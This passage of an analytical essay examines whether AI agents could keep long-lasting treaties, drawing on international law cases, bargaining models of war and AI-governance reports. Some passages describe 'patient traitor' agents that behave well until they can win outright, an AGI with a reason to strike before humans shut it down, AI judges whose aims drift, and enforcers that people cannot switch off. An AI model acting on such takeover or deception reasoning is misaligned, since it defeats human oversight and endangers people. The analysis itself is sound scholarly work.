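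Hungary argued that changed circumstances entitled it to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. It pointed to the end of communism, the project's falling economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, and has never released a state from a treaty on this ground. AI agents would find the argument even harder to make if they had signed their treaty expecting rapid technological change, because they could hardly call such change unforeseen.

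Courts also depend on states continuing to accept them. *Treaty-Following AI* gives the example of the World Trade Organization's appeal judges, who came to play a major role in interpreting the organization's rules even though its members had formally kept that role for themselves. The United States objected and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the judges could no longer hear appeals.

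### A judge from the day of signing

The judges in the San Juan case had to presume what the negotiators of 1858 had expected, since nobody could ask them. A mind stored at the signing, as Finnveden and colleagues propose in their Forethought report, could answer from memory. They designed the method for a single institution with one goal, but two parties to a treaty could adapt it as follows:

1. Before signing, both parties discuss the bargain at length with an AI system. They explain what each hopes to prevent and how the treaty should apply in many unusual cases. Alternatively, they could store copies of the agents that negotiated it.
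2. They freeze this judge and store copies of it, along with records of what both parties said.
3. When a dispute arises, they start several fresh copies. Nothing has happened to these copies since the signing that could have changed their aims, and they learn only what they need to know to decide the case.
4. Each copy hears the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies advise on how to brief the others, and then they all compare their conclusions.
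5. The parties' other agents follow the ruling, and consult the judge whenever they are unsure what the treaty requires.

If A and B had both told the judge in 2040 that they wanted to protect their computers from any kind of attack, the judge could rule against the microbe despite the narrow definition. The wording would matter much less to the judge than it does to a court.

| Who decides | Ban on "pulse weapons" as defined | Ban on "pulse weapons and all analogous weapons" |
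|---|---|---|
| Someone who applies the text literally | Allows the microbe | Can't tell |
| A human court | Probably allows it | Probably bans it, at least as a weapon |
| A stored judge | Decides by what both parties wanted to prevent | Decides in the same way |

A shared judge would also reduce self-serving interpretation. *Treaty-Following AI* distinguishes the best reading of a treaty, which a neutral judge would choose, from a merely defensible one that suits a lawyer's client. It predicts that states will want agents that consider their interests when choosing among defensible readings. Two such agents could apply the same treaty differently even if both were competent and honest.

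The judge could also give quick advice. B could have avoided the dispute by describing the microbe to a fresh copy of the judge before breeding it. But B could also describe thousands of weapons until it found one the judge would barely allow, so the parties might want to share all such questions with each other.

### Three signs that a judge has drifted

A fresh copy starts with the original aims, but what it learns about the case could change them. Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons to suspect such a change.

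**The ruling plainly contradicts the original aims.** Suppose the judge said in 2040 that neither party could ever build a weapon to destroy the other's computers. If a copy of the judge now says that B may build one, any sensible listener can tell that something has gone wrong.

The parties give a short, accurate summary of the new ruling to a copy that hasn't heard the evidence. If that copy is confident that the ruling breaks a rule it never wanted anyone to break, the copy that heard the evidence may have drifted.

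Copies might allow the microbe if they hear about recycling first, but ban it if they hear about ruined data centres first. If the order changes their rulings even though they agree it shouldn't, the rulings are unreliable.

The second test can't easily distinguish drift from learning. Suppose the briefed copy allows the microbe because every data centre in 2090 has wiring that the microbe can't eat. A copy that knows only about the wiring of 2040 might object strongly. The parties could explain the new wiring to it, but that same information might have misled the briefed copy. The third test avoids this problem because it compares copies that have all learned the same things.

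If the copies still disagree, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution choose an option that may not be ideal but is certainly not disastrous. Rivals would find this harder than a single institution. A would consider it safest to ban the microbe until the copies agree, but the ban would give A a reason to keep the copies confused. Allowing the microbe in the meantime would give B the same incentive. The parties could agree on a rule for such cases when they sign, but in any particular dispute the rule would almost always favour one of them.

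### Who teaches the judge?

Economists make a good case for leaving some questions to a future court, which will know more than the parties did when they signed. A stored judge remembers the bargain well because it has learned nothing since, but someone has to tell it what has happened in the meantime. A lawyer from 1858 could understand a tourist boat after a short explanation, but would need years of education to judge a dispute over data centres. The longer the treaty lasts, the more of the judge's knowledge will come from its teachers rather than from the parties who signed.

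Using many copies protects against some kinds of influence, such as the order in which evidence is presented. Ten pieces of evidence can be presented in about 3.6 million orders. If 5% of those orders would reverse the ruling, 20 copies briefed in random orders have a 64% chance of including at least one that disagrees, and 59 copies have a 95% chance. An agent that can copy software could easily do this. But if B leaves an important experiment out of the evidence, every copy will miss it, and their agreement will look more convincing than it should.

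Letting both parties present evidence, as courts do, would help, but either could still flood the public record with misleading material. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. The paper warns that a state could fake evidence of how countries have applied a treaty, which matters because Article 31 makes such practice part of the treaty's meaning. A judge that relied only on authenticated records would be harder to fool, but whoever authenticated them would gain much of the influence over its decisions.

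The judge also has to be more reliable if the world changes faster. Suppose a serious new dispute arises once every ten years, and 2% of rulings are so bad that they end the treaty. Bad rulings alone then give the treaty a 0.2% chance of ending each year, or a half-life of about 350 years. If AI speeds up technology so much that such a dispute arises every year, the half-life falls to about 35 years. To get back to 350 years, the parties would need a judge whose rulings end the treaty only 0.2% of the time, even though the cases would probably be less familiar.

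### When the parties never agreed

So far, A and B have wanted the same thing. But perhaps A signed because it feared losing its computers, while B feared an attack too sudden to respond to. A pulse weapon raises both fears, so they could agree on the ban without noticing the difference. The microbe takes weeks to work and raises only A's fear. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield begin their paper with the legal scholar Ian Macneil's remark that "a promise made and a promise heard are two different things".

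In the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, British officials and Māori chiefs agreed to texts that did not match. The English version gave Britain sovereignty over New Zealand. The Māori version, which most of the chiefs signed, gave Britain something closer to the right to govern and promised the chiefs full authority over their lands. Since 1975, a permanent tribunal in New Zealand has had the power to determine what the two versions mean. If each side had stored a perfect copy of a negotiator's mind in 1840, the two copies would probably still disagree today.

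If A and B trained one judge together, its questions about unusual cases could reveal the difference before they signed, and they could then write a better treaty. But negotiators sometimes choose vague words because they know they disagree and prefer an imperfect agreement to none. A judge that insisted on clear answers could prevent such treaties, including some that would have worked well for decades before anyone had to settle the difference.

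If the question never came up before signing, the judge would have no shared intention to report. It could ask what A and B would have agreed to if they had known about the microbe, but the answer depends on how hard each would have bargained. The judge would in effect be writing a new term, and the losing party could reasonably say it had never consented to that term.

### Preventing hard cases

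The parties could avoid such disputes by preventing hard cases from arising. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values can stay stable as long as nobody is allowed to examine it carefully. A and B could apply this to their treaty by banning research into organisms that digest plastic.

They would lose the recycling as well as the weapon, and they would know less about how to protect their computers if such a microbe evolved naturally or someone else bred one. A broader ban would cost far more. If it reduced the two economies' growth from 3% to 2% a year, after a century they would be about 38% as large as they would have been without the ban.

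A ban on research would raise its own questions of interpretation. Inspectors would have to decide whether the ban covered a study of soil bacteria, and a simulation could reveal the same facts without a laboratory. The parties would also have to know which fields might produce hard cases, and they could not learn that without studying some of them.

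## Does a treaty survive a shift in power or the arrival of outsiders?

Two agents may go to war if both expect one of them to become much stronger, even if they agree completely about what their treaty means, can read each other's minds, and never change their goals.

The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so some peaceful division always exists that would leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. The first is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength or resolve and a motive to misstate it, which inspection should help with. The second is the commitment problem, in which a side can't credibly promise to keep a deal. In Fearon's account, this can lead to war even if the sides have no secrets and their motives never change. Inspection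 and permanence, two of the three advantages claimed for AI agents, therefore don't remove this cause of war.

### Fighting before it is too late

Agents A and B share a flow of resources worth 1 a year. Both value next year's resources at 90% of this year's, so the whole flow is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. If they go to war, each side loses 1 and the winner takes everything from then on. A has a 50% chance of winning this year but only a 20% chance from next year, because B is about to become stronger.

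If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits a year, fighting will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so B will be able to offer terms worth 1 and A will have to accept them. B would promise better terms today, but nothing would make it keep that promise. B can hand over at most all of this year's flow. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to A, so A does better to attack.

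| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 4 | 4 |
| Peace without a binding treaty | at most 1.9 | at least 8.1 |
| A binding equal split | 5 | 5 |

B would prefer the outcome in the middle row, but A won't allow it. That leaves B to choose between war and a treaty that binds it, so B has as much reason as A to want B to be bound.

Peace can fail even if B turns out to be less greedy. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a test that doesn't depend on who makes the demands. From next year B can get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so without enforcement it will never settle for less than 7, which leaves at most 3 for A. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to A, still less than 4. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the rising side's gain in strength exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the gain is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3, and the saving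 is 2.

Smaller shifts are less dangerous. If B's chance of winning rises from 50% to no more than about 57%, A will keep the peace even if B later takes everything it can get. If B's chance rises above about 77%, only enforcement can prevent war. Between those figures, the outcome depends on how much B leaves for A.

Whether a treaty survives a shift in power depends on the shift's speed as well as its size. Suppose B takes all it can each year, and A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% in five equal yearly steps. B can prevent an attack every year by giving A a share of that year's resources, starting with 94% in the first year. If the same decline takes only four years, even all of the first year's resources are not quite enough, and A attacks. Negotiating more often wouldn't help, because in any one month B has only a month's resources to offer.

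Under the binding equal split, B gets 5 from the treaty but could get 7 by fighting next year, a gain of 2, or two full years of the flow. If A instead received the whole flow in the first year and slightly more than a third of it afterwards, A would still prefer the treaty to war, and B would gain only about 0.33 by breaking it. The enforcer would then need about a sixth of the penalty that the equal split requires. A treaty is easier to enforce if its terms account for a coming shift in power, but the parties can write such terms only if they foresee the shift.

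Fearon thinks this kind of preventive war has been more common than war started to gain the advantage of striking first, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Better information sometimes makes conflict more likely. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become more and more confident that Hitler wanted things it would rather fight over than concede, not because it was unsure what he wanted. An AI agent that could read a rival's plans might likewise discover that it could not satisfy that rival.

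### Does growth after AGI preserve relative power?

If every party grew at the same steady rate, the balance of power between them could stay the same even as the world changed enormously. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why AGI might end steady growth. Once machines can do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more machine workers, which then produce even more output. Growth then speeds up, and larger economies grow faster than smaller ones.

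The essay models this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*), where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting output and *k* controls how fast it grows. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 1.1 and 0.9, and *k* is 0.1.

| Years since the start | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 8 | 74% |
| 9 | 96% |

Soon after the ninth year the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit. But over half of the shift happens in the final year, and in Fearon's model a sudden shift leads to war. The smaller party would have to act while the balance still looked fairly even.

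Several things could prevent this. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so a country probably can't outgrow all the others unless it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though the essay notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar leap would give the United States about 70%. Cutting off trade would also be expensive at first, since no country makes everything it needs.

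The most convincing obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest is copying, because followers can adopt inventions that the leader had to work for, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* tentatively concludes that the leading country could do so only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong replied that AI would make such an effort much easier. If AIs did all the sensitive research, no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could join the project. That is plausible, though it assumes that the AIs wouldn't leak the secrets.

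History suggests that copying can be slow. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Modest differences in how countries use AI could matter too. RAND simulations of 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could raise an economy's annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. If one of two equal economies had that advantage for 20 years, it would end up about twice as large as the other.

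Growth after AGI will probably change the balance of power, at least for a time, although nobody can say by how much. The parties to a treaty have time to renegotiate if the gap between them widens slowly, as in the RAND simulations, but they may not if it widens at an accelerating rate.

A coalition may also split. Forethought's essay describes 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could outgrow the other 49 by trading only among themselves, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. After seven such rounds, only two people would be left in the coalition. Anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join the first coalition unless its members could bind themselves never to split. The essay suggests that AI might make such a promise credible, but the promise would have to survive the same shifts in power as any other treaty.

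### Strength that is hard to count

An AI agent can add to its strength by copying itself onto more chips, which takes far less time than training soldiers. Inspectors could look for the chips, but better algorithms would be harder to spot. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, notes that satellites can help a rival estimate a data centre's capacity but don't reveal which algorithms run inside it. A discovery that made every agent twice as efficient would add as much strength as doubling the number of chips, without any change visible from outside.

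In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two rivals could each expect to win. A secret cyberattack might also have disabled one rival's forces without its knowledge.

Even an agent that wanted to prove its strength might have trouble doing so safely. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. It might have won concessions by convincing the Russians of this, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI agent whose advantage was a software flaw unknown to its rival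 would have the same problem, because the rival would fix the flaw as soon as it heard about it.

Chips raise another difficulty because they are both something to share and a source of strength. States have faced the same problem with territory. Fearon showed in later work that a state can give up such territory piece by piece without war, as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Powell finds that a large enough shift can still lead to war. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the shift has to raise one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Powell doubts that a river or mountain pass would often make that much difference. A treaty might cause a shift that large if it gave an agent just enough chips to automate its own research.

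The most extreme shift would give one party a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to impose its will on everyone else indefinitely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance of this above 50% if a single country develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). By definition, nobody could then hold that country to its earlier treaties.

Fearon himself questioned in 2025 whether even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces, according to Rendall and colleagues. *Demonstrating Restraint* also regards a decisive advantage as unproven, noting that the holder would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation to an acceptable level, which would require many difficult things to go right at once. These doubts are reassuring only if the weaker side shares them. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear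 of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### A good record at low stakes

An agent could try to calm such fears by pointing to its long record of keeping promises. Leskelä explains that this might not count for much, because if the stakes keep rising, almost any agent will want to be honest while they are low, whatever it plans to do later. Once one party could eliminate all the others, it would also have few future dealings to protect, so its reputation would lose most of its value just when the others needed to rely on it.

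Suppose 80% of agents are honest, 10% cheat whenever they can, and 10% are patient traitors that behave perfectly until they can win outright. An agent with a spotless record isn't a habitual cheat, but it could be either honest or a patient traitor. The chance that it is a patient traitor is therefore about 11%, up from 10% before its record was checked.

Sacrifices made to reassure rivals have the same weakness. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a state that destroys some of its own resources to prove that it won't abuse its future power. A state that does plan to crush its rivals gains even more from avoiding an attack now, so it would sacrifice at least as much. The paper gives two reasons why present behaviour is a poor guide to later behaviour: a "type shift" changes what the state wants, perhaps because power has corrupted its leaders, and a "power shift" changes what it can get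 away with. An AI agent with stable goals would avoid type shifts but not power shifts.

Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them keep the peace, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

This can lead to war even when neither side is growing, if striking first gives a big enough advantage. Suppose the prize is again worth 10, each side loses 1 by fighting, and whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time. Each side can expect 5.5 from a surprise attack, so neither will hold back for less. Together they need 11, but there is only 10 to share. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a side that decides not to attack gives its rival the chance to strike first.

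Fearon doubts that this extreme case has happened often. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, they don't seem to have thought a lasting settlement was impossible. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to leave fewer workable bargains, which makes other disputes harder to settle. AI agents might come closer to the extreme if a cyberattack could disable a rival in seconds.

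### What would make the bargain easier to keep

The parties could give the stronger side something to lose. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests placing valuable resources in escrow, where a third party holds them and can destroy them if their owner attacks. Computer chips might suit this well, because B could keep using them remotely while they were held in another country. In the example above, chips worth more than 2 to B would deter it from breaking the equal split.

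But a deposit that looks huge today may be trivial after years of rapid growth. If B's economy and the prize both grew tenfold, the temptation would rise from 2 to roughly 20, so B would have to keep adding to its deposit. B might also take the chips back by force, although to be sure of succeeding it would have to attack A and the third party at the same time.

Another option is to stop B's growth from becoming military strength. If A and B put all their forces under joint control, along the lines discussed earlier, B's chance of winning a war could stay at 50% even as its economy grew. Fighting next year would then give B 4 instead of 7, and the equal split would need no further enforcement. They would have to set up joint control before the shift, because by next year A will be too weak to insist on it.

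B could also accept weapons with built-in limits. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes "active shields", which could fire only in response to an attack. Each side would prefer a definition of "attack" that it secretly knew how to exploit. Weapons that stop working outside their owner's territory would be harder to fool, because they would only need to detect their location. Inspectors would still have to check that B's new factories weren't building weapons without the limits.

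Strong defences would help even without joint forces. Suppose they halve an attacker's chance of winning, and A and B each hold half of the resources. If B attacks next year, it has a 40% chance of winning and can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, less than the 5 it already has. The stronger side then has no reason to break the treaty. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that the advantages defenders once gained from castles and trenches were temporary, but he thinks advanced technology could make a defensive advantage permanent.

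If that happened in space, as in his example of star systems, the first division would be decisive. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is still unclaimed. Forethought's growth essay warns that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming the solar system's resources in proportion to its economy at the time. Two powers that expected the balance to shift could agree on shares before either was able to settle space. They would need to enforce the agreement only until each had fortified its share.

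MacAskill also expects surprises to become rarer as civilisation approaches technological maturity, the point at which it has made every major discovery. After that, no new invention could suddenly make one party stronger, although a party could still grow by acquiring more resources. A treaty that survived until then might last a very long time. But power would shift fastest during the race towards maturity, so the parties would face the greatest danger while their methods of enforcement were still new.

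### Agents that never signed

An outsider can break a treaty without attacking anybody. If a third agent, C, offers to join B in a war against A, B's chance of winning might jump from 50% to 80%. These are the same numbers as in the first example, even though neither A nor B has grown.

Outsiders can also make a restriction too dangerous to keep, as Russia did for its neighbours that had joined the landmine convention. In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was fairly isolated. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, its government began to rearm. Two AI agents that had destroyed their weapons would also have to rearm if a well-armed third agent appeared.

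New states are rare, but a new AI agent could appear whenever somebody had enough chips to train or copy one. A signatory might deliberately create an outsider by building a successor that never accepted the treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers requiring each AI system to refuse to help build a successor unless the successor will keep the same promise. Even if the parties overcame the difficulties of binding successors, this requirement would not affect agents that non-signatories build without help from systems bound by the treaty.

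People would also be outsiders to a treaty made only among AI agents. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which human authorities can either trust an AGI or try to shut it down first. Suppose, for illustration, that a cooperative AGI is worth 10 to people, a shutdown is worth 2, and a takeover is worth −100. They should then shut the AGI down if they think it has more than about a 7% chance of turning hostile. An AGI that expected this would have a reason to act before they did.

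A peace treaty between two AI agents could make this worse, because it could look like an alliance to anyone left out. If people feared that the agents would divide the world between themselves, they might attack while they still could, for the same reason that A attacks B. Guaranteeing people a share might reduce that risk, but only if they believed the agents would honour the guarantee after people had lost the power to resist.

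The outsiders could eventually include alien civilisations, which might already be stronger than any from Earth when they met. Finnveden and colleagues cite models suggesting that such a meeting is probably billions of years away. The possibility limits claims about treaties that last for trillions of years, but it hardly affects the comparison with human treaties.

### Why assume that one institution dominates?

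Finnveden and colleagues avoid most of these problems by assuming an institution with uncontested military and economic power. Loyal AGI systems would do all the work it needed, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to cooperate. Opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could produce enough loyal systems to watch them all. It would notice any rivals while they were still small, so no dangerous shift in power would have time to develop.

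In principle, the institution could assign one AGI to watch each person constantly. The report estimates that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could do at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. But the report also cites past falls in the price of computation of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the cost to about $2.3 trillion a year, and according to the report, far less surveillance would probably be enough.

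Other AI systems could be harder to monitor than people, because a loyal system might not understand what a more capable one was doing. The institution would therefore have to keep the most capable AI for itself, possibly by banning anything better. The paper's main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a divided one would survive.

The assumption makes sense for their purpose of showing that extreme stability is possible, but it removes the situation that treaties exist to deal with. Two powers could become dominant together by building an institution that controls everyone else, and their agreement might then last a very long time. But the outsiders would live under a government they had never agreed to, which gives them a reason to resist it before it becomes too strong.

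If several roughly equal powers remain, a large enough shift in power between any two of them could end the treaty. Suppose each pair has an independent 0.1% chance per year of such a shift. The treaty's half-life is then about 690 years with two powers, 69 years with five (ten pairs), and 15 years with ten (45 pairs).

That calculation is too pessimistic if the others unite against whichever power is rising. If one of five equal powers doubled its strength, the other four together would still be twice as strong, and it would need four times its original strength to match them. But the four would have to notice the rise early, and each would have to trust the other three not to accept a better offer from the fifth.

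## Would AI agents want a treaty that cannot be changed?

Two agents could come to regret a treaty even if they stayed evenly matched and met no outsiders. States expect such regrets and usually write treaties they can leave, so a human treaty that ends early has sometimes worked as intended. AI agents might want the same freedom to leave, even if they were able to bind themselves permanently.

### Why states build in a way out

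Helfer compares a treaty's withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. A government that can leave if a treaty turns out badly risks less by signing, so more governments join and they can promise more. But each member knows the others can leave too, so it has less reason to rely on them, for example by closing factories it would need if the treaty collapsed.

Helfer finds that treaties fall into six main types:

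- A state may leave at any time.
- A state may leave only after a fixed number of years.
- A state may leave only at fixed intervals.
- A state may leave on only one occasion, such as a particular date or event.
- A state leaves automatically when it ratifies a certain later treaty.
- The text doesn't mention leaving.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not leave a treaty on its own if the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In those cases, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Some governments ignore this rule. North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause.

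Most exit clauses don't require a state to give reasons. Arms control treaties often do, but they let the departing state judge its own reasons. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences, for instance, allowed either country to leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Geneva Conventions of 1949 are harder to leave during a war, because a state that gives notice remains bound until peace has come and the people whom the conventions protect have gone home. AI agents could copy this design by allowing exit in calm periods but not during a crisis.

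Many treaties also expire on a set date. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, most of which had a fixed term. According to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, the share was just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80% for economic ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that states use fixed terms more when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that existing laws and institutions affect the choice.

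The international coffee agreements show why a fixed term can help. When exporting countries had to divide up quotas in 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Both groups could accept quotas that would soon expire. Between the agreements of 1962 and 1983, Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The cooperation lasted about 25 years through successive fixed-term agreements.

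Permanence can be a sign that a treaty demands little. Koremenos suggests that the coffee agreements changed their members' behaviour more than the convention against racial discrimination did, although the convention has no end date.

### Do the same reasons apply to AI agents?

An AI agent with stable goals would not need an exit clause to satisfy new voters or a new government. But the coffee quotas had fixed terms because nobody could predict how production and demand would change, and stable goals don't make the world easier to predict. If AI speeds up technological change, agents will face more uncertainty than states do and, by Koremenos's reasoning, should prefer shorter terms.

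Quick negotiation is another reason for short terms. Governments can take years to agree on a treaty, while AI agents might do it in an afternoon. Renegotiation is presumably a large part of the burden of fixed terms, so two agents might sign a new treaty every year where two governments would settle for one every decade. The agents could cooperate for centuries through a series of short treaties.

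However, agents whose treaty may end next year have to keep enough weapons to survive without it. Whether a permanent treaty is worth more than a flexible one depends largely on how much those weapons cost.

### When permanence is worth its price

Suppose agents A and B agree never to build a kind of factory that could produce weapons very quickly. Each gains 10 a year from the added safety and loses 4 a year by going without the factories. With probability *p*, a new technology will soon make the factories far more useful to A, which would permanently raise A's loss to 20 a year. Having no treaty is worth 0 to both.

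If the treaty is permanent, A and B can scrap their reserve weapons. If either can leave, each keeps some in case the other leaves, which costs it 2 a year. The table shows A's yearly gain.

| | A's cost stays at 4 | A's cost rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent treaty | 6 | −10 |
| Treaty that either may leave | 4 | 0, because A leaves |

Permanence is better for A on average if *p* is below one in six. More generally, if A saves *s* a year on weapons under a permanent treaty but loses *L* a year when things go badly, it should choose permanence when *p* is less than *s*/(*s* + *L*).

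B prefers permanence whatever *p* is, because its own cost can't rise, so it may be willing to pay A to agree. If *p* is 30%, a permanent treaty is worth an average of 1.2 a year to A and 6 to B, while a treaty that either may leave is worth 2.8 to each. If B pays A 2 a year to accept permanence, A gets 3.2 and B gets 4, so both do better than under a treaty that either may leave.

Leskelä lists arms races and other preparations for conflict among the continuing costs of agreements that nobody can enforce. Those preparations can also be dangerous. If the reserve weapons created a 1% yearly risk of a war in which A would lose 500, *s* would rise from 2 to 7, and A should accept permanence whenever *p* was below about 41%.

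The case for permanence is therefore strongest when the alternative is a ruinous war. Even then, as MacAskill notes in his Forethought essay, treaties that benefit both sides need not last indefinitely. A fifty-year treaty that neither side could leave early might save most of the money that a permanent one would save on weapons, while limiting how long A could suffer under it.

In this example, patience makes agents less likely to favour a permanent treaty, even though patient agents care about savings on weapons far into the future. Suppose A's cost has the same small chance of rising each year and never falls once it has risen.

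| Value of next year's gains compared with this year's | Permanence is better if the yearly chance of a rise is below |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.02% |

Patience makes a permanent treaty less attractive, because a patient agent gives more weight to distant years, when the treaty will almost certainly be more burdensome. Fixed goals don't help, because the treaty will still have become a more burdensome way for the agent to achieve them. Patience would count less against permanence if the burden could fall as well as rise.

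### When every party wants new terms

Suppose A's cost does rise to 20. The permanent treaty then leaves A 10 a year worse off than no treaty would, and B 6 a year better off. If A pays B 8 a year to agree to end the treaty, each gains 2 a year, leaving aside the cost of rearming. So both do better with a treaty they can end only by mutual agreement than with one nobody can end.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, states can end a treaty at any time if all the parties agree, and under Article 59 they can replace it with a later treaty on the same subject. AI agents that had jointly built an enforcer could normally rebuild it together if they all came to prefer other terms, unless they had designed it to block changes even when they all agreed.

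MacAskill expects that digital minds will be able to make their own preferences permanent. Two agents could therefore also edit themselves so that they never wanted to revise the treaty. They would then keep it even if it served their other goals badly.

Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that the parties to a contract can be better off if they have to keep the original terms even when both later want to change them.

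This could happen when a penalty hurts both sides. Suppose A and B share a power station worth 5 to each, and tell the enforcer to destroy it if either cheats. B could gain 3 by cheating but would lose 5 if the station were destroyed. Once B has cheated, however, both want to save the station. B offers A 1 to cancel the penalty, and A accepts. B still comes out 2 ahead, and because it can foresee this, it cheats. An enforcer that refused to cancel the penalty even if both asked would deter B, and would probably never have to destroy the station.

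Being unable to renegotiate can also protect a weaker party from pressure. A shop puts a time lock on its safe so that robbers gain nothing by threatening the clerk. Similarly, a stronger party would gain little by threatening an agent that has no power to agree to new terms.

The drawback is that such an enforcer would treat an honest change of mind the same as a coerced one. Davis (2006) notes in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts* that courts seem reluctant to uphold clauses that forbid later changes to a contract, although some legal scholars think such clauses could benefit the parties. Such an AI would also raise the earlier worry about enforcers that people can't switch off.

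A delay might be a good compromise. If joint changes took effect only after five years, B could not cancel the penalty in time, but a bad term wouldn't last forever.

### Deals that have to come early

Review is least attractive to a party that expects to be weaker when it happens. Moorhouse's Forethought paper on sharing resources after AGI assumes that the United States and China don't yet know which of them will be weaker. Suppose each holds 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will become dominant and control 10,000 units, while the other will end up with 1.

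If each power values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, an even chance of winning is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give it 5,000. The table shows how much would be left over if each power received just enough to prefer a deal to the gamble.

| The leading power's chance of winning | Share of all resources left over |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
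| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

The possible gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win, and disappears once somebody has won. Moorhouse concludes that the powers must make such deals early or not at all. Both powers would accept an equal split until one has about a 92% chance of winning.

These gains depend heavily on how the parties value resources. A power that valued every unit equally would consider the even gamble worth 5,000.5 units, so it would gain nothing by accepting 5,000. An AI agent that wanted to make as much of something as possible might value resources this way, and would then have no interest in sharing them for safety.

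Moorhouse also discusses deals between individuals. Someone who would have more use for resources if a certain moral theory were true could trade with someone who would not. They could agree to have a future AI model judge whether the theory is true. Existing courts might not enforce such a deal if it committed their future income.

A fixed term would limit the damage from a bad early deal. Moorhouse suggests that powers could start by dividing only the resources they are likely to use within about 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be.

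But if one power is much stronger at renewal, the new terms will favor it, and the weaker one will lose much of the protection it wanted from an early deal. Both may also race to gain strength before the renewal date. The Antarctic Treaty is still in force decades after its review date, but none of its signatories could have used Antarctica to overpower the rest.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Forethought's summary proposed that the United States and China should instead build a joint superintelligence that pursues "the good", which would also solve the problem of enforcement. Another replied that the two countries should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely. An advantage of the second proposal is that the two governments can lift a ban later, whereas they might never be able to undo a mistake in a superintelligence.

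### Early mistakes and unequal terms

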